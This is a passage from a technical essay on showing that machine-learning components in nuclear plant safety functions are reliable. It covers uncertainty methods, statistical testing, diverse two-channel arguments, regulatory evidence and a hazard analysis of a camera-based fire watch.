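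Wang and colleagues tried both methods on NAMAC twins. With an uncertainty limit taken from the training data, one ensemble accepted 978 of 8,129 wrong estimates. Redefining a wrong estimate as one with an error above 1.5°C alone removed all the false acceptances, but the ensemble still rejected 1,805 correct estimates. Raising the uncertainty limit far above anything in the training data reduced those rejections to 86 but allowed three false acceptances.

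Those final figures are impressive, especially as the 1.5°C tolerance is much tighter than DARE's 10°C. However, the researchers chose both limits using the same 14 accidents they reported results on, so new accidents would probably produce more mistakes, as they did for DARE after tuning. The researchers also advise caution with an uncertainty limit so far above the training values.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods on measurements from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. The models predicted how the neutron flux varies along the fuel, and each method gave a band that should contain 95% of the measurements. Ensembles gave the narrowest bands and Monte Carlo dropout the widest. Bayesian neural networks, which replace each fixed weight with a range of likely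 values, fell in between.

Wu and colleagues warn that the ensemble may understate its uncertainty where the flux varies a lot. A monitor based on the ensemble could then accept too many wrong outputs, and one based on dropout might reject too many correct ones. But in an artificial test where they knew the true uncertainty, the ensemble was among the most accurate methods and dropout gave almost the same uncertainty everywhere. No method was best in both tests, so a developer has to test the chosen method on the plant's own data.

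The SAFARI-1 comparison also provides little evidence about unfamiliar conditions. The past measurements covered only about 100 of the 600 millimetres over which the control rods can move, and the researchers found that gaps in the data had little effect on the results they showed. A monitor has to work when the reactor leaves that range, where ten networks trained on the same data may agree because they all make the same mistake.

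### Conformal prediction

Unlike ensembles, conformal prediction provides a mathematical guarantee of how often the true value will fall within a stated range. Developers measure the model's error on each example in a set of data kept out of training. Suppose they have 99 examples and want to cover 95% of new cases. They sort the errors by size and take the 95th smallest. If it is 8°C, they report every new estimate as plus or minus 8°C, and the true value will fall within that range at least 95% of the time.

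The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but only if the new cases come from the same source as the examples set aside. An unfamiliar accident breaks that condition. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases. If 90% of cases are normal operation and the range is right in 99% of those, it can reach 95% overall while being right in only 59% of the remaining cases, which could be the accidents.

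In its simplest form, conformal prediction is no use as a monitor, because it gives every estimate the same range and so can't show which ones are doubtful. In *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining*, Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne (2026) add networks that predict how large the error is likely to be for each input. They tested this on a model that estimates how readily materials in reactor fuel absorb and scatter neutrons, using 10,000 simulations. The ranges were much narrower than those from simpler versions of conformal prediction at the same coverage, and the true values that fell outside them did so by much less.

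A monitor could reject any estimate whose range is wider than the plant can tolerate. But the added networks learn from the same simulations as the original model, so they may also be wrong about unfamiliar inputs. Nichols and colleagues point out that no method can use a limited set of examples to guarantee coverage for every individual input. Developers can get a separate guarantee for each group of cases, such as normal operation and loss-of-flow accidents, if they have enough examples of each. For a real plant, nearly all the accident examples would have to come from simulation.

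## How reliable is such a system, and how can that be shown?

Developers usually report a trained model's accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. A safety analysis needs the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective function fails when the plant needs it. A model can have high accuracy and still have a high probability of failure on demand. For example, if a fire detector is tested on 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show a fire, and its only errors are 50 missed fires, its accuracy is 99.5% even though it missed half the fires.

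Testing only on fires removes that imbalance, but the test fires must also resemble the ones the plant will have, in the right proportions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that each test case must be as likely to occur in testing as in service. Engineers call the mix of cases in service the operational profile. The profile matters for ordinary code too. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission report on testing trip software points out that the same program may be more likely to fail in one kind of accident than in another, because temperatures and pressures follow different patterns and exercise different parts of the software.

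Accuracy is also measured on single inputs, while a demand is a whole event that can include many inputs. Suppose a detector misses 10% of fire pictures and gets ten pictures of each fire. If the misses were independent, it would miss one fire in ten billion. But if a pipe hides the flames, the detector will probably miss them in all ten pictures, so it could actually miss close to one fire in ten.

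### How many tests does a claim need?

Testers can measure the probability directly by simulating demands and counting failures. If the software fails with probability p on each demand and the demands are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is no higher than some limit b, the testers need enough tests that software exactly at the limit would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

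(1 − b)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − b) ≈ 3/b

The table also gives the testing time if each simulated accident lasts 200 seconds, as in the EBR-II tests, and runs in real time.

| Limit claimed | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Testing time for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 7 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 69 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 1.9 years |

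Real targets fall in this range. The software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, had to achieve 10⁻³, and its hardwired secondary system 10⁻⁴. A report from STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, quotes a national requirement that a reactor trip fail less than once in 100,000 demands, "with a good confidence".

If one test fails, the testers need about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to support a failure probability of 10⁻³. In practice, engineers would fix the fault, which creates a new program, so the count would restart from zero.

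If each of the 310,000 wrong estimates that DARE rejected counted as an independent test, the same arithmetic would support a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. But the estimates came from only 765 simulated accidents. If those accidents were independent and typical of the plant, they would support a claim that DARE accepts a wrong estimate in at most about 1 in 250 accidents.

*A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability* (2016) describes how Brookhaven and Idaho national laboratories jointly ran such tests on a real trip system, the control system of an experimental loop in Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor. According to the NRC's report on the work, an automated platform fed in the signals for each test case and recorded when the system produced a trip signal. Larger numbers of tests would benefit from faster simulation. The University of Bristol's *New statistical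 testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a model that runs the software on simulated hardware, which could let testers run many copies at once.

### Tests that are not independent

Failures often cluster. An aircraft may stay in bad weather for some time, or one failure may corrupt the software's memory and cause the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe clustering with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The software then passes n tests in a row with probability:

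(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10⁻³ and λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. The software then passes 3,000 tests 74% of the time, instead of 5%, and the testers need about 30,000 tests to support the same claim. If λ is 1, the software passes any number of tests with probability 99.9%, so more testing provides no further evidence.

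Successive video frames are an example of clustered inputs. A tester can reduce the problem by counting each fire as one test, resetting the system between tests and choosing each fire at random.

The calculation also assumes that the testers can recognise a wrong answer. If they check a fuel-temperature model against a simulation whose temperatures are 15°C too low, they will count estimates with the same error as correct, however many tests they run.

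### Using what the assessor already knows

The 30,000-test figure is calculated without using anything the assessor knew beforehand, such as how carefully the developers worked. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. Few assessors could justify a complete prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference they state only a few beliefs and use the least favourable prior that fits them.

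Suppose the assessor can say only that there is a probability θ that the software meets a development goal ε, which is stricter than the required limit b. In the worst case, software that meets the goal only just meets it, and software that doesn't is only just worse than b. After n successes, the assessor's confidence that the software meets the limit is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

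In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the goal is 10⁻⁵, the limit is 10⁻⁴ and the assessor starts out 75% confident that the software meets the goal. The formula gives 95% confidence that the software is within the limit after about 20,500 successes. An assessor who starts at 10% needs about 57,000. The assessor of a trained model is likely to start nearer 10%, because its makers cannot offer a line-by-line review of the weights as evidence.

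Doubts about independence can make a long run of successes less reassuring. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who sees a 5% chance that successes come in clusters. As successes accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. This happens because software that meets the limit but sometimes fails becomes less and less likely to pass every test, while bad software with perfectly clustered outcomes passes almost any number. A very long run of successes therefore begins to suggest that the tests were unusually easy or that failures went undetected. The sensible response is to investigate those possibilities rather than stop testing.

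Confidence does not collapse in this way if the software might have no faults at all. If an assessor starts out 70% sure that it has none and sees a 5% chance that failures cluster, confidence levels off at about 93%. But Salako and Zhao do not expect driving software to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Much the same is true of a camera-based fire detector. A few isolated failures among many successes can help here, because they are evidence against clustering, but each one also means that the testers need many more successes.

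*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed. The worst case for "the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴" differs from the worst case for "the system will handle its next 40 demands", so an assessor cannot calculate one worst-case prior and use it for every claim.

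### Retraining and changes to the plant

Tests run before retraining were of a different program, but they are still some evidence about the new version if the assessor has grounds to believe that it is no worse. An assessor who is 95% confident in the old version and 90% confident that retraining did no harm can be at least 85% confident in the new one. However, higher average accuracy is poor evidence that retraining did no harm, because the new model may be better on common inputs but worse on rare ones.

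A change to the plant can weaken the evidence even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model handles every slow pressure rise correctly but fails on one fast rise in 100. If 1% of demands are fast rises, its probability of failure per demand is 10⁻⁴. If a new pump raises that share to 10%, the probability becomes 10⁻³.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to both situations by having the assessor state how the failure rates before and after the change are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related approach for self-driving cars, in which developers start with a limited deployment and expand it as safe operation accumulates. This approach suits a fire-watch camera that a person can back up at first, but not a trip function,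 which might go years before its first real demand.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Testing alone can hardly support a claimed failure probability much below 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels is unsafe because the same hard demands can make both fail, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to multiply two other numbers instead. Littlewood began this work in the early 1990s, when assessing Sizewell B. Its primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, but its secondary system is simple enough to make that claim at least plausible.

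Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Either can trip the reactor. A fails on a random demand with probability p_A. B is "perfect" if it will never fail to trip when it should, however long it runs, and p_B is the probability that it is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, which cannot happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. Then:

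P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next, so a demand hard enough to make A fail cannot introduce a fault into B. However, the calculation makes the very pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B is useless.

The assessor doesn't know either number exactly, and the same worry may affect both estimates. For example, if A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that could defeat both channels:

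P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates, excluding those shared causes. With 10⁻³ for P_A, 10⁻² for P_B and 10⁻⁵ for C, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from C, so improving either channel can at best halve the total. For similar reasons, British assessors often reject claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

Testing can provide an estimate of P_A, but P_B is harder to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for software with extensive testing and mathematical proof, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience estimating it. A single failure in testing would disprove the claim of perfection.

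Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, suggest that C is the hardest of the three to estimate, and examine what can be concluded without it. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻². If nothing is known about how those beliefs are related, the guaranteed upper bound on the system's failure probability is about 0.05, because both beliefs may be wrong together, and both probabilities could then be as high as 1. If the assessor is also certain that A's probability is no higher than 10⁻³ and B's no higher than 0.1, their second theorem lowers the bound to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

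### Does a learned channel with a hand-written monitor qualify?

The learned channel can serve as A, because the result requires only an estimate of how often A fails. That estimate has to come from representative demands, so the model's test accuracy cannot be used. The monitor serves as B, which is the harder role, and the table applies the condition for B to monitors from the earlier examples.

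| Monitor | Could it be perfect? | What it adds to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature monitor with a proven switching point and its own sensor | Plausibly | Multiplies A's failure probability by P_B |
| Lidar monitor in the car experiment | No, it missed about a quarter of crashes or more | Nothing |
| DARE | No, it can confirm a mistake in the training data | Nothing |
| Thermal fire camera | No, a smouldering fire may stay too cool to detect | Nothing |

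Three of these monitors can still be very useful. But an assessor who knows that B is imperfect must set P_B to 1, and the bound is then no better than A's failure probability. The assessor therefore has to measure the benefit by testing A and B together.

Correct code does not make a monitor perfect. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 stalled and rolled violently. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics, which blanked the main displays when the pilots most needed them. The monitor followed its specification exactly, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the link between a monitored quantity and the actual danger has its own failure probability, which varies with the situation and does not belong in P_B. Temperature is a good quantity to monitor in the heated loop because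 the danger is itself a temperature.

A controller works all the time, so its failures have a rate instead of a probability per demand. Littlewood and Rushby's version for this case is:

rate of unsafe failures ≤ M + F_A × P_B

F_A is how often the controller would break a safety limit without the monitor, and M covers failures of anything the two share. Suppose a learned controller would exceed a temperature limit once in ten years and P_B is 10⁻³. Then F_A × P_B is 10⁻⁴ a year. But if the controller and the monitor share a thermometer that fails dangerously once in 1,000 years, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻³ a year, and nearly all of it comes from the thermometer.

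After the model is retrained, the assessor must re-estimate F_A but can keep P_B, provided the monitor's proof covers every command the equipment can carry out. The bound holds even if the monitor misses every one of the model's failures, which was the danger in the car experiment.

### Software in a plant's risk assessment

A plant's probabilistic risk assessment needs a failure probability for every important component, including components that have not been tested 30,000 times. It combines these probabilities using fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that disable a function. Idaho National Laboratory developed the BAHAMAS method to estimate software failure probabilities early in a project, when there are few test results. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment*, Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022) pair it with ORCAS, a method for software with plenty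 of test data.

BAHAMAS assumes that software failures begin as human errors during development. The analyst picks a failure, such as a bistable processor that does not send its trip signal, and lists its possible causes. The analyst then estimates how likely people were to make mistakes in each development task and how likely reviewers were to catch them. From these estimates, the analyst calculates the probability of the failure using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities.

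The last step divides that probability between failures of one processor and shared failures. The beta-factor method does this with a fixed fraction, β, which represents the shared part. The figures from Zhang and colleagues work out as follows:

| Failure of a bistable processor | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One processor alone | 1.55 × 10⁻⁴ | 83% |
| All processors in one division | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% |
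| All processors in every division | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5% |

In the whole-system calculation, jammed control rods contribute much more to the risk than shared software failures. The digital trip system also has a lower failure probability than the analogue one it would replace (1.3 × 10⁻⁶ against 4.3 × 10⁻⁶). Zhang and colleagues describe this as a reduction to about half, but it is a reduction to 30%.

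The 5% share looks too low for four channels that run identical software on nearly identical readings. If all failures were shared, the probability of losing every division would be 22 times higher, and four copies of the same network would be close to that extreme.

The human-error basis also fits a trained model badly. An analyst could count a mislabelled picture as a human error, but the absence of a kind of fire from the training pictures need not be a mistake anyone made in a particular task. Shorthill and colleagues handle machine learning separately, using DARE. Both Idaho reports state that their results demonstrate the methods on limited design and test information and do not evaluate real systems.

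### What operating experience provides

Analysts could in principle check such estimates against failure records from working plants. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, searched an American industry database and the narrower set of event reports that American plants must send to the NRC.

| | Reports to the NRC, 2016–2023 | Industry database, 1997–2023 |
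|---|---|---|
| Digital events | 43 of 1,580 reports | 636 of 2,104 events screened |
| Hardware involved | 23 | 489 |
| Software involved | 20 | 178 |

In the industry database, 31 events involved both hardware and software. The digital share of the reports to the NRC rose from 1.4% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023, which could equally be due to more digital equipment or less reliable equipment. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor trips over those eight years, or about one per reactor every 40 years, given that roughly 95 reactors were running.

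The study gives no failure rates for digital components, because the records do not consistently show how many devices were in service, how long they ran or how many demands they received. In the industry database, 88.5% of the hardware events and 61.2% of the software events also have no known cause.

Even perfect records would provide little evidence about the probability of failure on demand. The 19 trips were about 5.6% of all unexpected trips, so the whole fleet had about 340 in eight years. If all of these had been successful demands on the same digital trip system, they would only support a claim that its failure probability is no higher than about 1 in 110.

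Liu and colleagues also recommend separating common cause failures in which redundant digital channels fail together from those in which a single digital failure disables several pieces of plant equipment. For the second kind, a risk assessment should directly model the link between the digital failure and the equipment instead of using a beta factor. An earlier Brookhaven study that they cite found 97 digital events in reports from 2005 to 2015, of which 18 were confirmed or possible common cause failures.

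### Can software reliability be quantified at all?

A failure probability is meaningful for software, despite the common objection that software is deterministic and either handles an input correctly or doesn't. Nobody knows which demand will come next, so a fixed program that mishandles one demand in 1,000 has a failure probability of 10⁻³ in the same sense as a worn relay. The same is true of a network with fixed weights.

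The more serious objection is that the available methods cannot demonstrate the levels of reliability people want. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* warned in 1993 that the most demanding requirements were often near or beyond the limit of what anyone could demonstrate. For critical aircraft systems, the usual target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. By the rule of three, which divides three by the target failure rate, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years on one machine.

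*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development records, such as how quickly testers found defects, because such prediction methods did not give trustworthy results. This criticism applies fairly strongly to BAHAMAS, which also uses information about the development process. It applies much less to statistical testing, which IEC 61508 highly recommends for validating software at its most demanding safety level.

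The NRC takes a middle position. In Regulatory Guide 1.152, on computers in safety systems, it declines to endorse quantitative reliability goals as the only way to meet its reliability rules, but it accepts that a figure based on analysis, testing and operating experience can add confidence. Another NRC report describes digital systems as a special challenge for risk assessment, partly because software can fail in ways that analogue equipment does not. An applicant with 30,000 successful tests would therefore still have to meet the requirements for design, independence and protection against common cause failure.

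That caution seems right for a trained model. A figure of 10⁻³ from representative, independent tests is meaningful, and a plant can use it for channel A. Supporting a figure of 10⁻⁶ for the model alone would take about three million such tests, and they would still leave out any accident that nobody had thought to simulate.

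## What evidence should an assessor ask for?

For ordinary safety software, the developer normally gives the assessor test results and documents that link each requirement to a part of the design, a piece of code and a test. A trained model's weights can't be linked to requirements in this way, because nobody chose them one by one to meet a requirement. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the British nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), warns that the lack of a specification makes hazard analysis very difficult and limits what testing can achieve.

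In 2021 Al Rashdan and colleagues compared camera-based models with the US requirements for digital control systems and looked for evidence that could fill the gaps. They present the result as research, not licensing guidance.

| Requirement | Conventional evidence | Difficulty with a trained model | Proposed substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design control | Approved requirements and a record of every change | The training pictures are part of the design, and many come from unchecked public collections | A controlled local copy of the pictures; automated checks on their quality |
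| Independent verification | Review, an alternative calculation or testing by people who did not do the design | Reviewers cannot interpret the weights, and test pictures may overlap with training pictures | Separate data and tools; methods that show what influenced an answer |
| Predictable behaviour | The same output for the same input, within a known time | Training twice on the same pictures gives two different models | Fixed test cases with acceptance limits; a worst-case response time |
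| Configuration control | Version records for code, tools and documents | Public data and models change outside the developer's control | Version records for data and models; tools that flag added pictures |
| Dedication of commercial parts | Proof that a part made outside the nuclear quality system is as good as one made inside it | Makers of public models probably did not have nuclear plants in mind | A comparison of the maker's process with nuclear requirements, with extra tests to fill the gaps |
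| Failure analysis | A list of the ways each part can fail, and the effects | The model can be wrong when no part has failed | Corrupted weights, frozen pictures and late or missing answers added to the list |
| Performance measures | Results against set acceptance limits | A good average score can hide missed fires | Counts of each kind of error, with limits centred on missed fires |

### Training pictures

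Developers often gather pictures with automated tools and never look at most of them. A quality check can reject a blurred picture, but it won't detect steam labelled as smoke. An assessor can ask two people to relabel 300 pictures chosen at random. If they find no mistakes, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong. In a collection of 50,000 pictures, that could still mean about 500 wrong labels.

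A correctly labelled data set is still inadequate if it leaves out conditions that matter. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, ask for data that are relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between classes, and complete, meaning that they cover all the conditions that matter. In their example of a car that has to recognise stop signs, they list levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden, which make 1,728 combinations. Collecting 100 pictures of each would take 172,800 pictures, although some of the combinations cannot occur.

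In the example, the collection has too few pictures of heavy rain, so the developers add artificial ones. An assessor should then ask for test results on pictures of real heavy rain, because the network may have learned to recognise signs only in artificial rain.

### Independent checks

Nuclear quality rules call for verifiers who are independent of the designers in technical judgement, management and budget. The industry's rule of thumb is that good verification takes as much work as the design. But two separate teams may still download the same pictures, so some test images may also be in the training set. Suppose a detector finds 99% of the fires it saw in training and 90% of new ones. If 30% of the test fires were also in the training set, it will find 92.7% of the test fires, and its miss rate will appear to be 7.3% instead of the 10% expected on new fires.

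Al Rashdan and colleagues suggest that developers could get fresh test data by creating pictures with a generative network, altering existing ones (for example by rotating them), or collecting a separate set by hand. Only the hand-collected set is convincing as independent evidence. A generator learns from existing pictures and may never produce a kind of fire missing from them, and a rotated picture still shows the same fire.

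Paterson and colleagues want the verification pictures to be deliberately difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Difficult pictures help find faults, but estimating a failure probability requires representative ones. The assessor should therefore ask for both a representative test set and a difficult one, and keep their results separate.

Since reviewers can't interpret the weights, Al Rashdan and colleagues also suggest tools that show which part of a picture influenced the answer. If the tool highlights the fireman instead of the flames, the reviewer has found a fault. Finding no fault is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because the reviewer has looked at only some of the pictures.

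### Is a trained model inherently non-deterministic?

A standard image network is a fixed calculation once the developers freeze its weights. Apart from a complication in the arithmetic, Al Rashdan and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe a system that uses such a model as "inherently non-deterministic". Their main evidence is that two training runs on the same machine with the same pictures give different models, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. That difference does not make either finished model unpredictable.

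Computers round their results, so the order of a sum can matter. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums between many small units, and with some settings the order can vary from run to run. The effect is usually tiny, but it can move a score from 0.4999999 to 0.5000001 and trigger an alarm set at 0.5.

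Developers can make the component give identical outputs for the same picture by keeping the hardware, the software libraries and the number of pictures processed at once unchanged, and by choosing routines that always add numbers in the same order. The assessor can check this by asking them to run 10,000 stored pictures through the component, then repeat the run after a restart, under full load and on the spare computer. Every output should match the original to the last bit.

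A repeatable model can still be too sensitive to small changes in the image. Two pictures of the same gauge taken a second apart differ slightly because of camera noise, and the model might output 50 for one and 53 for the other every time. To expose this, testers have to vary the light, angle and noise by known amounts and record how much the readings change.

The assessor should also ask how much performance varies between training runs, because the plant may need to retrain the model one day. If ten runs on the same data produce models that miss between 1% and 6% of the test fires, the assessor can infer little from one good model about how well its replacement will perform.

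### Freezing and retraining the model

The version record has to cover everything that can change an answer, including the weights, the software libraries, the program that prepares the pictures and the alarm threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, will usually reduce false alarms but make the system miss more fires, even though the weights stay the same. The record should also list the training pictures and labels, so that if someone later finds a batch of mislabelled steam pictures, the developer can identify every model trained on them.

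A model that keeps learning in service has no fixed version to assess. Adelard points out that its developer would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is unlikely to be feasible in most cases. If incoming data could corrupt the model, Al Rashdan and colleagues would turn off continuous learning and retrain the model in controlled batches. They also warn that a connection to an outside picture database could let an attacker teach the model to misread gauges.

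After each retraining, the assessor should ask for the new average and which answers changed, because a model can improve on average while failing on cases it used to get right. Suppose the old model missed 20 of 1,000 test fires and the new one misses 15. The new model may have learned to catch 15 of the original 20 and started to miss 10 that the old one caught. The assessor should ask why it now misses those 10.

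The developers also need new test fires from time to time. If they keep adjusting the model until it passes the same test, the test gradually becomes part of the training.

### Models from outside the nuclear industry

Plants can buy ordinary commercial parts for safety-related systems through a process called dedication. Engineers specify the characteristics that matter, then check that the delivered item has them. These might include a camera's resolution and the temperatures it can withstand. For software, they include the quality of the development process.

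Fire detectors often build on public models such as YOLO, a family of object detectors. Al Rashdan and colleagues propose comparing the maker's process with nuclear requirements and reconstructing missing design documents, but they concede that conventional dedication may be infeasible for such models. The plant can freeze a copy and test it thoroughly, but it probably can't find out how thousands of people labelled the original pictures. A safer approach is to make no claims about how the public model was developed and to rely on tests of the finished detector and on a backup that works differently.

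The same problem can arise inside a laboratory. If researchers wrote a prototype without following nuclear quality procedures, the developers may have to write the software again, keeping only the lessons from the prototype.

### Missed fires and false alarms

A missed fire is usually worse than a false alarm, so Al Rashdan and colleagues recommend measures that emphasise misses. They list about ten, and the choice of measure can determine which detector passes. In this invented example, two detectors each process 10,000 one-minute clips, of which 200 show a fire.

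| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Fires missed | 20 (10%) | 4 (2%) |
| False alarms | 49 (0.5%) | 294 (3%) |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| F-measure | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| G-mean | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The F-measure is the F1 score used earlier for DARE. The G-mean is the square root of the product of the share of fires found and the share of fire-free clips that raise no alarm. A scores higher than B on accuracy and the F-measure but lower on the G-mean.

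The plant could instead decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed fire. On these clips, B is better if that number is more than about 15, and most plants would surely choose a higher one. But at these rates B would also raise about 43 false alarms a day, and the staff would soon stop trusting its alarms. Even A would raise seven a day. The assessor should therefore set separate limits for the share of fires missed and the number of false alarms a day before anyone sees the results. The test also needs more fires. To support a limit of one miss in 100 with 95% confidence, a detector would have to find about 300 independent test fires without missing any.

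### What can formal verification prove?

Formal verification can prove something about every input in a range, whereas a test checks only one input. Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise, another does the same for −x, and the network adds the two outputs. A verification program can calculate that each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove that the network's output stays below 1.5.

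The program can then split the range at zero. In each half, one of the units always outputs zero, so the sum cannot exceed 1 and the proof succeeds. Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases. Verification programs avoid most of these cases by splitting only where the bounds are too loose.

This is practical for small networks with few inputs, including many controllers, although the harder cases for the collision-avoidance networks described earlier took days. The 2026 check by Christensen and colleagues tested every grid point but did not prove anything about the points in between.

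To show that the plant stays safe, engineers have to prove that the controller and a model of the plant together stay within limits. Even a complete proof about the controller's commands is not enough, because each command changes the measurements that follow. Engineers also have to verify the version they will install, because the original proof no longer applies directly if they later round the weights to fit a cheaper chip.

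Networks that process camera images are much harder to verify, because a single high-definition picture contains about 6.2 million numbers. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verification methods could not handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications. Where verification works, it mostly proves local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular picture do not change the network's answer. They describe a tool, DeepCert, that can prove this for more realistic changes, such as fog up to a certain density.

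A robustness proof covers only variations of the pictures in the verification set, and it doesn't show that the original answer was right. If a detector mistakes a fireman for a fire, it could be proved to make the same mistake on every variation of that picture the proof covers. An assessor should ask exactly what the developer proved, for which inputs, and how much of the required range remains unproved.

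### A hazard analysis of the fire watch

The usual failure analysis examines how each part of a system can fail. This suits a power supply better than a machine-learning model, which can be wrong while every part works. *Hazard analysis for identifying common cause failures of digital safety systems* (Bao, Shorthill and Zhang, 2020) quotes NRC staff who found that the method does not deal with common cause failures rooted in an engineering deficiency. The paper adds that most serious accidents involving software came from faulty requirements, which the code followed correctly.

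The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* (RIL-1101) helps reviewers look for such causes in a developer's organisation, processes and methods. For a fire detector, reviewers could examine in the same way how annotators are trained and who approves new pictures.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands in a system instead of its parts. The analyst identifies the losses to prevent, diagrams who or what controls what, and asks how each command could lead to a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts the method to AI, describes each unsafe command in five parts: its source, the type of error, the command itself, the context and the resulting hazard.

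Suppose the sprinklers in a cable room are out of service and a camera system has replaced the human fire watch. One unsafe command occurs when the camera system (source) does not give (type) the fire alarm (command) while a cable is burning and the sprinklers are off (context). The fire can then spread to cables needed for a safe shutdown (hazard). The table lists possible causes of this and the other types of unsafe alarm.

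| Unsafe alarm | Where the cause lies | Example | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Data | No training pictures of almost colourless flames | Thermal camera |
| | Model | Threshold too high | Limit on missed fires; control of the approved threshold |
| | Hardware | Frozen picture | Frame counter |
| | People | Workers put scaffolding in front of the camera | Check of the view every shift and after any work in the room |
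| Given when there is no fire | Data | Firemen appear mostly in pictures of fires | Training and test pictures of firemen without fires |
| | Model | Camera noise pushes a borderline score over the threshold | Alarm only after several pictures agree |
| | Hardware | A failing sensor turns the picture orange | Check of the picture's colours against a reference card in the room |
| | People | Someone welds without telling the control room | Work permit that hands the watch to a person |
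| Given too late | Data | Training pictures show only large fires | Training and test clips that start at ignition |
| | Model | Too many pictures have to agree | Limit on the total response time |
| | Hardware | An overheated processor slows down | Watchdog timer |
| | People | Operators delay because most alarms are false | Limit on false alarms; timed drills |
| Stopped too soon | Data | Few pictures of flames hidden by their own smoke | Test clips that continue until smoke fills the room |
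| | Model | The score drops as smoke hides the flames | Alarm that stays on until a person resets it |
| | Hardware | The fire burns through the camera's cable | Loss of signal counts as an alarm |
| | People | An operator sees no flames on the screen and resets the alarm | Visit to the room before any reset |

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the studies it surveyed treated each component as a single block. That approach would group the data and model causes together as "wrong output". Separating them helps because they need different remedies. More pictures may fix a gap in the data, but they won't stop an alarm from switching off when smoke hides the flames.

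Some remedies also work against each other. Waiting for ten pictures to agree reduces false alarms, but with one picture every two seconds, it delays a real alarm until 18 seconds after the first detection. The designer has to include that delay in the response-time limit.

### Several cameras with the same fault
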